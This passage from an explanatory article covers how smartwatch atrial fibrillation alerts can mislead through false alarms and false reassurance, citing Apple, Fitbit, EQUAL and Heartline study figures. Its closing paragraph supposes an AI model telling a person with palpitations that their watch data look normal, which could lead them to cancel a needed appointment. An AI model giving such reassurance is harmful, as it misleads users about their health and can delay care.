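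Published accuracy figures can mislead for the same reason. TechTarget reported an analysis in which the Apple Watch correctly gave no alert to about 97% of people without atrial fibrillation, compared with only 79% for Fitbit. If Fitbit's figure applied to everyday use, about a fifth of healthy wearers in Fitbit's large study would have received an alert, but only 1% did. The analysis probably included different features and sicker patients, and its researchers cautioned that results could differ where the condition is rare.

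### The costs of false alarms and false reassurance

An alert can lead to worry, appointments and further tests. If the Apple study were scaled up to 40 million adults, about 200,000 would need follow-up, according to a research summary from the Canadian Medical Association. Whether the alerts are worthwhile depends on what the follow-up involves. A heart patch is harmless, so many people may accept two false alarms for each correct one. They would accept far fewer false alarms if each alert led to a biopsy.

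Human review can reduce the burden. In EQUAL, trained nurses reviewed recordings within 24 hours and discussed suspicious ones with a cardiologist before anyone called the patient. Emergency visits were no more common with the watch (5.9%) than without it (8.3%). Microsoft does not describe any such review for Copilot Health's insight cards. An assistant could also ask the user to repeat a measurement before suggesting an appointment, unless the symptoms require urgent care.

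EQUAL was too small to show whether patients benefited overall from the additional diagnoses. Everyone diagnosed in the trial started taking a blood thinner, which can prevent strokes but also cause bleeding. TCTMD noted that earlier screening trials had mixed results. Heartline, a study of more than 34,000 older adults, was designed to examine clinical outcomes as well as early diagnosis. It was due to report in March 2026.

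False reassurance is harder to measure because nothing prompts a follow-up test. In the Apple study, an end-of-study survey found 3,070 new diagnoses of atrial fibrillation made independently of the app, compared with 153 detected through it. The lack of an alert is therefore not proof of a normal heart rhythm. More than half of the episodes found with the watch in EQUAL caused no symptoms, so feeling well does not prove that the rhythm is normal either.

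The lack of an alert is riskiest for people who already have symptoms. In the invented example with a prevalence of 1%, only about one in 940 people without an alert has the condition. If the prevalence is 20%, as it might be among people with palpitations, the figure is one in 39. An assistant that tells such a person their watch data look normal could persuade them to cancel an appointment they need.
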